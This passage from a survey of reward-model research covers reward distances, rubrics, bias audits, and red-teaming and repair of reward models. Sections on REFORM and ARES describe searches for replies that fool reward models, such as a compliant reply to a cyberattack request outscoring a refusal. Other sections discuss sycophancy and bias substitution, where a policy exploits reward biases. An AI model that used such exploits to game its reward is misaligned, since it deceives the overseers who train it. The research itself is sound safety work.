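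Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated burning building, where the machine has to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. They learned a reward from demonstrations with AIRL and generated 800 pairs to explain it. They evaluated the pairs with a neural network instead of people. The network learned from the pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features such as the average distance from an object, and then predicted the rewards of behaviour it hadn't seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. It learned more from pairs from the full search than from pairs from a simpler method, and much less from randomly generated pairs.

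So the pairs contain usable information about the reward, but a person would likely learn less from them than a network that can process 800 examples and 46 features at once. The search also discards actions that the trained policy gives a probability of 0.3% or less. This keeps the examples realistic, but it steers the search away from behaviour that a policy would never produce, which is where querying the reward is most useful.

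### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Watching a trained policy may not reveal whether the learned reward is good or bad. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The machine goes to A under either ranking. If A later becomes unreachable, a machine following the learned reward goes to C, which the user likes least. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to argue for comparing the reward functions themselves.

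Their distance, called EPIC, has to ignore differences that never matter, namely shaping and scale. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another. Shaping that lowers the reward for leaving $s$ lowers it for every step out of $s$, so subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ cancels it. The term with $s'$ does the same for the state that the machine enters. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

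$$D(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It can also distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff, which are 0.27 apart. They share a best policy as long as every move succeeds, but if the machine sometimes slips, one of them makes a longer route along the top row worthwhile.

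For finite environments, Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for $R_B$ has a regret, measured by $R_A$, of at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

where $K$ is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy uses a transition more often than it occurs in the chosen set. The bound also holds for new dynamics if the set covers the transitions that matter there. It is loose, however. In the four-cell corridor, with two actions and a set that weights all combinations equally, $K$ is 32 and the bound is more than 100 times the distance, while the regret can't exceed 1.

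In experiments, the distance predicted performance better than the bound would suggest. Gleave and colleagues used the maze from the AIRL paper, in which the wall is moved. The columns below give the distance from the true reward and the true return of new policies trained after the move.

| Reward | Distance | Return in the altered maze |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true rewards | 0.03 | −6.3 |
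| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −29.1 |

AIRL's state-only reward failed here, although it had nearly matched the true reward in the original experiment. In the unaltered maze, the policy trained alongside the reward did well, with a return of −5.4, but a new policy trained on the finished reward got only −27.3. Measuring the distance would have revealed the problem before anyone trained the new policy.

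Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to defeat their own method. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The 0.40 in the table comes from transitions that mix random and expert behaviour. With random behaviour alone the distance is 0.02, and with expert behaviour alone it is practically zero, because neither reaches the spot often enough. A small distance, like a low test error, therefore shows only that the rewards are similar on the transitions used to compute it.

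Another difficulty is that the standard form pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as jumping from cell 1 to cell 4. This is deliberate, since those transitions might become possible under new dynamics, but a learned reward hasn't been trained on anything like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compare this to using a household robot's reward function to score teleporting across the room. They trained rewards for a simulated robot arm. Using transitions from random actions, EPIC placed a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from true rewards (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182), but policies trained on the first scored 33, compared with 82 for the second.

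Wulfe and colleagues replace the random pairs with next states from a model of the environment, and their distance ranks the two rewards correctly. But it assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same, so it can't be used to compare rewards across environments, which was part of EPIC's appeal. It is also unreliable when all the moves available at a given moment have nearly equal rewards, as they do for a robot that moves in tiny steps.

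Both distances require something to compare the learned reward with. Benchmarks supply a true reward, but people usually learn a reward because they don't have the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models trained in different ways. They reason that the largest group is more likely to be right, but this argument is weaker if the models learned from the same comparisons, because they may share the same faults.

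One can also compare two policies without training, by measuring how much their action probabilities differ. This compares only their current behavior. In the example with states A, B and C, two policies that both go to A would look identical, and the difference between their rewards would not show until A was out of reach.

### Rubrics extracted from a reward model

For language models, developers have tried to make rewards readable again by writing them in ordinary language. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI start with a finished neural reward model and search for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that reproduces its preferences. One language model proposes rubrics, and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of replies. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics whose verdicts most closely match the reward model's.

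They did this for two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and called concrete results "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and sounding confident. The experts' rubric favoured direct answers and penalised invented details. A third reward model scored web pages by their appearance, and its rubric ranked usability low. In one example, it had given the higher score to an attractive page with broken buttons.

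The best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs. Such a rubric can reveal a bias but can't rule one out, since the bias may lie in the verdicts it fails to reproduce. For the experts' reward model, the search also moved away from explicit rules. Rubrics from the middle of training gave each criterion a percentage weight, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, but the later, more accurate ones mostly dropped the weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

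The method needs only a probability for each pair of replies. A DPO policy's implicit reward provides one, so in principle a developer could also extract a rubric from a directly trained policy. Sodhi and colleagues also fitted rubrics to the users' choices without a reward model, but those rubrics reached only about 64%, perhaps because individual choices are noisier than the reward model's outputs.

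### A reward built from a constitution

Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a rubric would change a trained policy in the intended way. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this with a reward that is readable from the start. They had a language model turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each describing a single behaviour with its own scale. Excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback, for instance, are separate items. They used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. The reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum,

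$$r_\beta(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{89}\beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the reply's score on item $i$. A language model assigned the scores. The same model also read the constitution and ranked the replies as wholes, and the researchers fitted the weights $\beta_i$ to about 800 such rankings. They did this separately for three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters, then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed pool, and trained the model to imitate those replies.

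Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the political right, including on seven groups of political topics left out of training. The range of positions this produced was comparable to the spread among existing models. Raising the weights on helpfulness made replies more helpful but also more harmful, because the researchers had chosen prompts where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. The two adjustments were largely independent, though raising the helpfulness weights moved some models slightly to the left.

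Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the clearest example of why a readable reward is useful. The grader measured it by asking the model the same question without the user's opinion and checking whether the judgement changed. Anyone reading the list of weights could see that the reward for one of the models, Gemma, had a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Penalising sycophancy then made the models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it, even for types of text that were not in the training data.

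A single weight is still hard to interpret because scores on the 89 items are correlated. With only 800 rankings, a positive weight on one item may partly compensate for a negative weight on a similar one. The change in behaviour after the correction is better evidence than the weight itself that the item measured something real.

Gaebler and colleagues also examined what a rubric can't express by altering a growing share of preferences about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric-based reward hardly did. The rubric's discrimination item measures whether a model treats men and women differently but not which group benefits, so no weight on it could reward stereotypes specifically. The comparison isn't quite even, because the neural models received additional training only on the altered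 preferences, while the rubric's weights also had to fit 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. The same restriction also keeps out desirable preferences if the rubric has no item for them.

### What the grader hides

The list of weights is readable, but the scores come from a neural network. The robot arm's reward calculated the distance between the glass and the laptop geometrically, whereas "sycophancy" in a rubric means whatever the grader gives a high sycophancy score. Gaebler and colleagues found that some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even under the strongest penalty. They attributed part of it to grading errors, because a sycophantic reply with a mistakenly low score escapes the penalty. The grader was also the model they were about to train, so it could have the same blind spots when scoring replies as when writing them.

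A rubric therefore makes only part of the reward readable. With explicit weights, a reader can see how much each criterion counts, but has to query the grader to find out which replies it scores as meeting that criterion. When the judge also combines the criteria, as in the later rubrics of Sodhi and colleagues, the trade-offs are hidden again. The rubric still gives the developer smaller questions to check. People can check whether a reply changed when the user's opinion was removed more easily than whether a score of 7.3 for overall quality is right.

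It is also unclear how well such a reward withstands optimisation. Gaebler and colleagues only chose among existing replies, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might find replies that exploit the grader or some behaviour the rubric omits. Their procedure doesn't depend on RLHF's two-stage training. A developer could relabel a set of comparisons with the edited weights and then run DPO on them, which would train the policy directly while keeping the readable criteria.

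## Measuring biases in language reward models

Most reward models come without a rubric, so finding out what they reward requires querying them. Auditors score many inputs that differ in only one respect and look for a consistent difference in the scores. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that popular reward models penalise the names of some minority groups, favour some stereotypes, and score replies partly by values that come from the underlying language model and not from human comparisons.

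### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model penalises hedging. The auditor scores two replies to a question about whether a glass of water can stand next to a laptop. The reply "A spill could ruin it" scores 3.1, and "I think a spill could ruin it" scores 2.6. The replies are otherwise identical, so the difference of 0.5 must come from "I think". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference means the reward model predicts a 62% chance that a person prefers the plain version.

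The result from one pair could be due to chance, so the auditor repeats the test on 200 prompts. If the plain version scores higher on 150 of them, the log-odds are $\log(150/50)$, or about 1.1. A value of 0 would mean that neither version wins more often.

A reward model returns a number, which makes it easier to test than a language model's own answers. A language model may refuse to answer, ignore the options or change its answer when the format of the question changes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gives these problems as a reason to study reward models instead.

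That number has no fixed unit, however. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) swapped male and female pronouns in sentences about 60 occupations. The average size of the change in score was 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, mainly because the two use different scales. They therefore compare reward models by how often each version of a sentence gets the higher score, which doesn't depend on the scale.

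An auditor can also keep the reply fixed and change the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test with pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, gave identical replies higher scores under the white and male versions of the prompts. A reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so this difference alone doesn't show discrimination.

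In the test, a reply also scored higher under the prompt for which the language model had written it, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus depends on the reply as well as the prompt, so it can change which reply scores higher.

Controlled comparisons find only the biases that the auditor thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates choosing which biases to test by proposing explanations for scores that conflict with human preferences and keeping the explanations that pass a counterfactual test.

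### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every possible one-token reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they didn't have to choose features in advance. A token is a word or part of a word, and each language model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built from either Meta's Llama models (about 128,000 tokens) or Google's Gemma models (about 256,000). At the time, they knew of no major laboratory that had released a reward model, so the results may not apply to those used to train commercial chatbots.

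Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The word "blacks" was also near the bottom of its list. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" the highest score. Its lowest scores went mainly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the entire vocabulary.

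Christian and colleagues suspect that identity terms appear too often in the rejected replies in the training data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. They couldn't check this directly because developers document their training data poorly. A search for low-scoring replies of two or three tokens supports their explanation, at least for the Gemma-based model. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring replies to both a question about the greatest thing ever and one about the worst thing ever. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group, since a model that had only learned hostility to the group should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question.

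The scores for "best" and "worst" weren't opposites. For example, evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive or negative each word is, this tendency remained in two of the ten models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. How common a word is shouldn't affect its reward, so the researchers suspect that the language model's original training still has some influence on the scores.

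The researchers then compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two items from Wikipedia they rank higher. For a random pair of items, a reward model agreed with the visitors' overall ranking about 65% of the time (a Kendall correlation of 0.29), while two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time (0.55). Visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

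The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they ranked things shown in pictures, while the reward models judged replies to a question. People might find "Black people", or the name of any other group, an odd reply to a question about the greatest thing ever. The low rank is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a comparison of several groups on the same prompt would be.

### Values inherited from the base model

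In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated why one reward model ranked "love" first and another ranked "freedom" first. They took words for agency, such as "success" and "ability", and words for communion, such as "family" and "friendship", from a psychological dictionary. They scored these words with the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

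On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but they were clear among the highest-scoring replies. On average, the top ten tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

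The probabilities that the base models assigned to these words had the same bias, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. To test whether this was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same.

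They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The final difference shrank as the data grew and closed at roughly 100,000 comparisons. But a reward model that started from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from the Llama-based one with the largest set. Two published reward models, one from each of the original families, also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

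The figure of 100,000 comes from one contrast in values and two small base models, so it is not a general threshold. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove the bias with fewer comparisons.

One likely reason reward models inherit these biases is that ordinary comparisons seldom require a choice between freedom and love. The comparisons leave that part of the reward undetermined, so it depends on the base model. In McKinney and colleagues' grid experiment, the scores outside the data were close to arbitrary, but here a developer could predict their pattern from the base model. This also complicates Malik and colleagues' advice to copy a good reward model's recipe, because the same comparisons can produce different values when the base model changes.

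### Whose opinions score highly

Many questions have no correct answer, and an auditor can only ask whose answers a reward model favours. Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question $q$, Elle scored every answer option $c$ and converted the scores into shares:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{\exp r(q,c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp r(q,c')}$$

The next step was to compare these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. If two options score 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. If 60% of a group chose the first option, that differs from its 73% share by 13 percentage points, so the alignment is 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

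The reward models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On average, they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The models' rankings agreed much more for income groups (0.91) than for US citizenship (0.05).

These results are hard to interpret because the conversion into shares depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores in the example by ten keeps the options in the same order, but the shares become almost 100% and 0%, and the alignment falls to 0.60. On a second dataset, the alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another, and differences in scale could explain some of that range.

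The spread of a reward model's scores could also affect how groups rank. If the scores are close together, every option gets a similar share, and groups with divided opinions will appear well represented whichever options the model favours.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding to the prompt a description of the group, an instruction to answer as one of its members, or a survey question with the group as its answer. The effects on alignment were small (0.064 to 0.148), and the reward models usually matched the group better without the addition. In a test of stereotypes, steering made two reward models more likely to favour the stereotype and one less likely.

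A developer therefore couldn't have relied on a prompt to make these reward models represent a particular group. Most of the data are from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond better to such prompts.

### Benchmark scores and stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores are also less biased. They evaluated 16 explicit reward models and 11 directly trained policies, using the policies' implicit rewards as scores. One test gives a context such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and compares the scores of two continuations, "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen".

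Across all 2,123 pairs, a widely used 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork seems almost neutral. The breakdown by type of stereotype shows otherwise.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Biases in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Of the 16 explicit reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

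Among the 24 systems with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religious ones more (0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37, which could be chance). The link for race and religion came from differences between families of base models and disappeared within a family. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, although reward models from the same family often share training data too.

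Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. In the pronoun test, the reward model ArmoRM scored the female version higher about as often as the male version. Yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely, so an auditor who used only the pronoun test would have passed the model.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In the original pronoun test, the prompt was just the beginning of a sentence, and Skywork scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence raised this to 39%.

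Another reward model, InternLM2-7B, seemed to put avoiding stereotypes ahead of relevance. In 56% of pairs, it scored an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a bruised knee, above a stereotypical one that fitted the context. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to 13%, and the model slightly favoured stereotypes overall. The apparent trade-off may have arisen because the original prompt contained no instruction.

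The largest change occurred in a test of everyday moral judgement. A reward model with 70 billion parameters ranked the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of pairs when the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable and the reply just described one, but in 99.6% when the prompt asked for an acceptable action. An auditor can easily mistake the effect of a badly worded prompt for a fault in the reward model.

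Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train policies on these reward models, and neither did Elle. A bias in the score may have a large effect on a policy or none. Under the RLHF penalty, a reply that scores 0.15 too high becomes about 1.2 times as likely relative to the others if $\beta$ is 1, but 4.5 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference policy almost never gives that reply, neither increase will be visible.

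### The same tests on a policy

An auditor can also apply these tests to a policy, using the probability of each reply in place of its score. Christian and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma models and found the results messier than reward scores. Words such as "The" and "A" often ranked near the top because many replies begin with them. A reply's probability also depends on its length and on how common its wording is. Even when two replies differ only in using "he" or "she", their probabilities may differ because one pronoun is more common in that kind of sentence.

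Comparing the policy with a reference policy removes much of this effect, as DPO's implicit reward does. But it creates a new problem for a search of the whole vocabulary. If one policy gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, although neither policy would ever produce the token. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

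$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The meaningless token now scores almost zero. A word whose probability rises from 5% to 30% scores 0.31. To check the measure, the researchers trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the measure identified them. When they then compared Llama with Gemma, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, so researchers can use this kind of audit to find the same difference in values without a reward model.

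The weighting hides any preference about replies that both policies rarely give. With an explicit reward model, the auditor can examine those replies too.

The implicit rewards of the 11 directly trained policies were close to neutral on gender and occupational stereotypes, whereas most explicit reward models favoured the stereotype. But an implicit reward measures only how a policy differs from its reference policy, so a policy that kept its reference's stereotypes would also look neutral. To find out whether users will encounter stereotypes, an auditor needs to examine the policy's own probabilities or replies.

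## Red-teaming and repairing reward models

A developer can try to repair a fault in a separate reward model by searching for replies that it misranks, adding comparisons that rank them correctly, retraining the reward model and then training the policy on the new scores. The developer can then repeat the search with the new reward model and policy.

Suppose a reward model scores "I think a spill could ruin it" below "Sure." The developer adds comparisons in which hedged warnings are preferred to careless permission. If the reward model learns to apply this preference generally, it will also rank replies about phones and radios correctly, and the policy can learn from its scores on thousands of replies that nobody has compared. An error in the new comparisons would spread to the policy in the same way.

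### Searching with the reward model's own scores

A person who looks for misranked replies by hand will find only the kinds that come to mind. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automate the search with a method called REFORM. It starts from a recorded comparison in which people preferred reply $y_+$ to reply $y_-$ for a prompt $x$. A failure is either a new reply $y'_+$ that is clearly good but scores below the bad one, or a new reply $y'_-$ that is clearly bad but scores above the good one:

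$$r(x,y'_+)<r(x,y_-)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x,y_+)<r(x,y'_-)$$

The method searches for good replies with low scores by generating text with a language model trained on the preferences, which should keep the replies good. At each step, it considers the model's five most likely next tokens and favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find bad replies with high scores, it uses a language model that favours bad replies and chooses tokens that raise the score. The reward model was trained to score complete replies, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide, but the search still finds failures. In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with scrambled capital letters, scored −1.2, while a reply that went along with the request scored 2.1.

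Two simpler searches, which altered replies without using the reward model, also found bad replies with high scores but mostly failed to find good replies with low scores.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repair on two collections of safety comparisons. They wrote variants only for the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work had found that such pairs influence training the most. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

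| | Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Comparisons after adding failures | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Accuracy before repair | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy after repair | 62.7% | 67.0% |

Each test set had 512 pairs, so the losses in accuracy amount to three and nine pairs, which could be due to chance. To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang padded the test replies, or repeated, misspelled or capitalised the harmful words in them. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the repaired reward models less than that of the originals, although capitalisation was a slight exception. Policies trained on the repaired models' scores were about as readable as before and, according to a language model judge, at least as harmless.

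The method assumes that a language model trained on the preferences writes good replies. Other language models checked samples of its output, but people didn't label the new pairs. If the language model sometimes writes a bad reply, the repair trains the reward model to score that reply highly.

Retraining from scratch also mattered. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the old BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Penalising changes to its hidden representations raised this only to 52.3%. A developer repairing a reward model this way should therefore keep the original comparisons.

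### When the policy and the reward model fail together

A reward model can correct a policy's mistake only if it gives that mistake a low score. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore test both models on the same prompts. A language model writes prompts that place a harmful request in a plausible setting, and for each prompt it also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. The policy answers each prompt, and a judge rates the answer. The reward model scores the two prepared replies. Testing then concentrates on the kinds of prompts that have exposed failures.

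| What fails | Policy's answer | Score for harmful replies | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | Safe | High | Retrain the reward model |
| Policy only | Harmful | Low | Train the policy further |
| Both | Harmful | High | Retrain the reward model, then the policy |

The formula for the best policy under the RLHF penalty shows why the last row is the most serious. Suppose a policy gives a harmful reply to some prompt 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reward model scores that reply 2 points below the safe one, training reduces its probability to about 5%. If the reward model scores it 1 point above the safe one, training raises its probability to 54%. The average reward rises in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the training results whether the harmful reply has become more or less likely.

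If a reward model fails to penalize a harmful reply, the fault does little harm as long as the policy almost never gives that reply. But if the developer reuses the reward model with a policy that gives it more often, both models fail on the same reply.

Liang and colleagues repaired a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. They collected 4,000 failures and added general comparisons and examples of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. As a baseline, they ran the same two-stage repair with 10,800 ready-made safety comparisons. The first three rows of results show the share of answers that a language model judged completely safe.

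| Test | Before repair | Ready-made safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Much of the improvement didn't require repairing the reward model. When Liang and colleagues kept the original reward model and trained only the policy on 3,000 ARES prompts, the policy reached 94% on StrongReject and 86% on HarmBench. The full repair reached 91% on HarmBench with 2,000 failures, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The reward model's faults evidently limited the policy's score on HarmBench, but much less on StrongReject.

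The repair raised the reward model's accuracy from 78.7% to 94.8% on a difficult set of requests that a model should refuse, and lowered it from 95.2% to 93.4% on requests that sound dangerous but should be answered. Accuracy on chat and reasoning hardly changed. The examples of wrongly refused requests kept this side effect small. Without them, the repaired policy refused 19% of harmless prompts.

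In a second round of red-teaming, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Both models had just trained on failures from the same kind of search, so the drop is weak evidence of how they would handle other attacks. Liang and colleagues tested only single text prompts and left out some known attack techniques. The judge seems reliable for these prompts, since three security researchers agreed with all its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones in a sample of 100.

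### Editing the scorer

A developer who knows which feature distorts the scores can try to remove its influence without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, four of them recent. To correct a bias against hedging, they fed each reward model the same answers with and without an expression of uncertainty and averaged the hidden representations of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. They then subtracted this direction from the hidden representation $h$ of every reply:

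$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, the edit removes everything that lies along $p$. If the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, the edited reward is

$$w\cdot h'=w\cdot h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

so each reply loses only the part of its score that came from that direction. In the earlier example, "I think" lowered a reply's score from 3.1 to 2.6. If the two representations differ only along $p$, both replies get the same score after the edit.

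The edit reduced three biases, though not equally well in every reward model:

- **Length.** Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to mathematics problems with correct ones, some of them padded to an average of 477 words. The oldest reward model favoured padding. Several recent ones penalised it so strongly that they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected. The edit narrowed the gap in both cases.
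- **Hedging.** When the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The edit reduced this loss.
- **Position.** In multiple-choice questions, the reward models favoured answers in particular places on the list. The edit significantly reduced this in three of the five.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct choices was 62.1% before the length edits and 62.8% after them.

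The strength of the edit has to be chosen carefully. A good reward model should favour "confidence: high" after a correct answer and "confidence: low" after a wrong one. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Fein and colleagues could choose a suitable strength because they knew the correct answers, but developers often don't know them for open-ended tasks.

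The edit did not work well for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they favored a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it either also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. Evidently, a single direction couldn't separate flattery from justified agreement.

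Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on which language model a reply resembles. For each of ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they calculated how probable a reply was under that model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high number means the reply is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 replies, the correlation between this number and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

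This correlation doesn't prove that the reward models respond to style itself, because replies typical of a better language model may be better replies. Fein and colleagues suspect that the preference data, in which these families are common, is the cause. They suggest that sensitivity to style may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' reward models worked best with policies of the same lineage. They also argue that removing one direction can't solve the problem, because style is entangled with content in ways that vary between prompts. A developer who reuses a reward model with a policy from another family should therefore check whether the reward model still favours the better replies.

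### Bias substitution

Removing one bias can lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and Fein raise this objection to methods like their own in a second paper. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

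They tried $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The replies became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence predicted less reliably whether an answer was correct. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

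Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging adds words and that reward models tend to favour confident replies, so dropping the hedges improves both parts of the score. This may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because a shorter reply also leaves the model less room to work out an answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

A test of the reward model alone can't reveal this problem. Suppose a policy can give a long, careful, correct reply or a short, confident, wrong one. The reward model scores them 3 and 2, but the first score includes a 2-point bonus for length. Removing the bonus leaves scores of 1 and 2. If the reference policy gives the wrong reply 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy gives it 8% of the time before the correction and 40% afterwards. If the reference policy gives it only once in a million attempts, the correction does almost no harm.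 Any test on a fixed set of replies has the same result in both cases, because the reward model is the same.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed from a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved or been overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true reward of every reply in the set. The RewardBench 2 results after Fein and colleagues' edits therefore can't rule out substitution. Their best-of-64 test is more informative because it evaluates the replies that the edited reward model selects.

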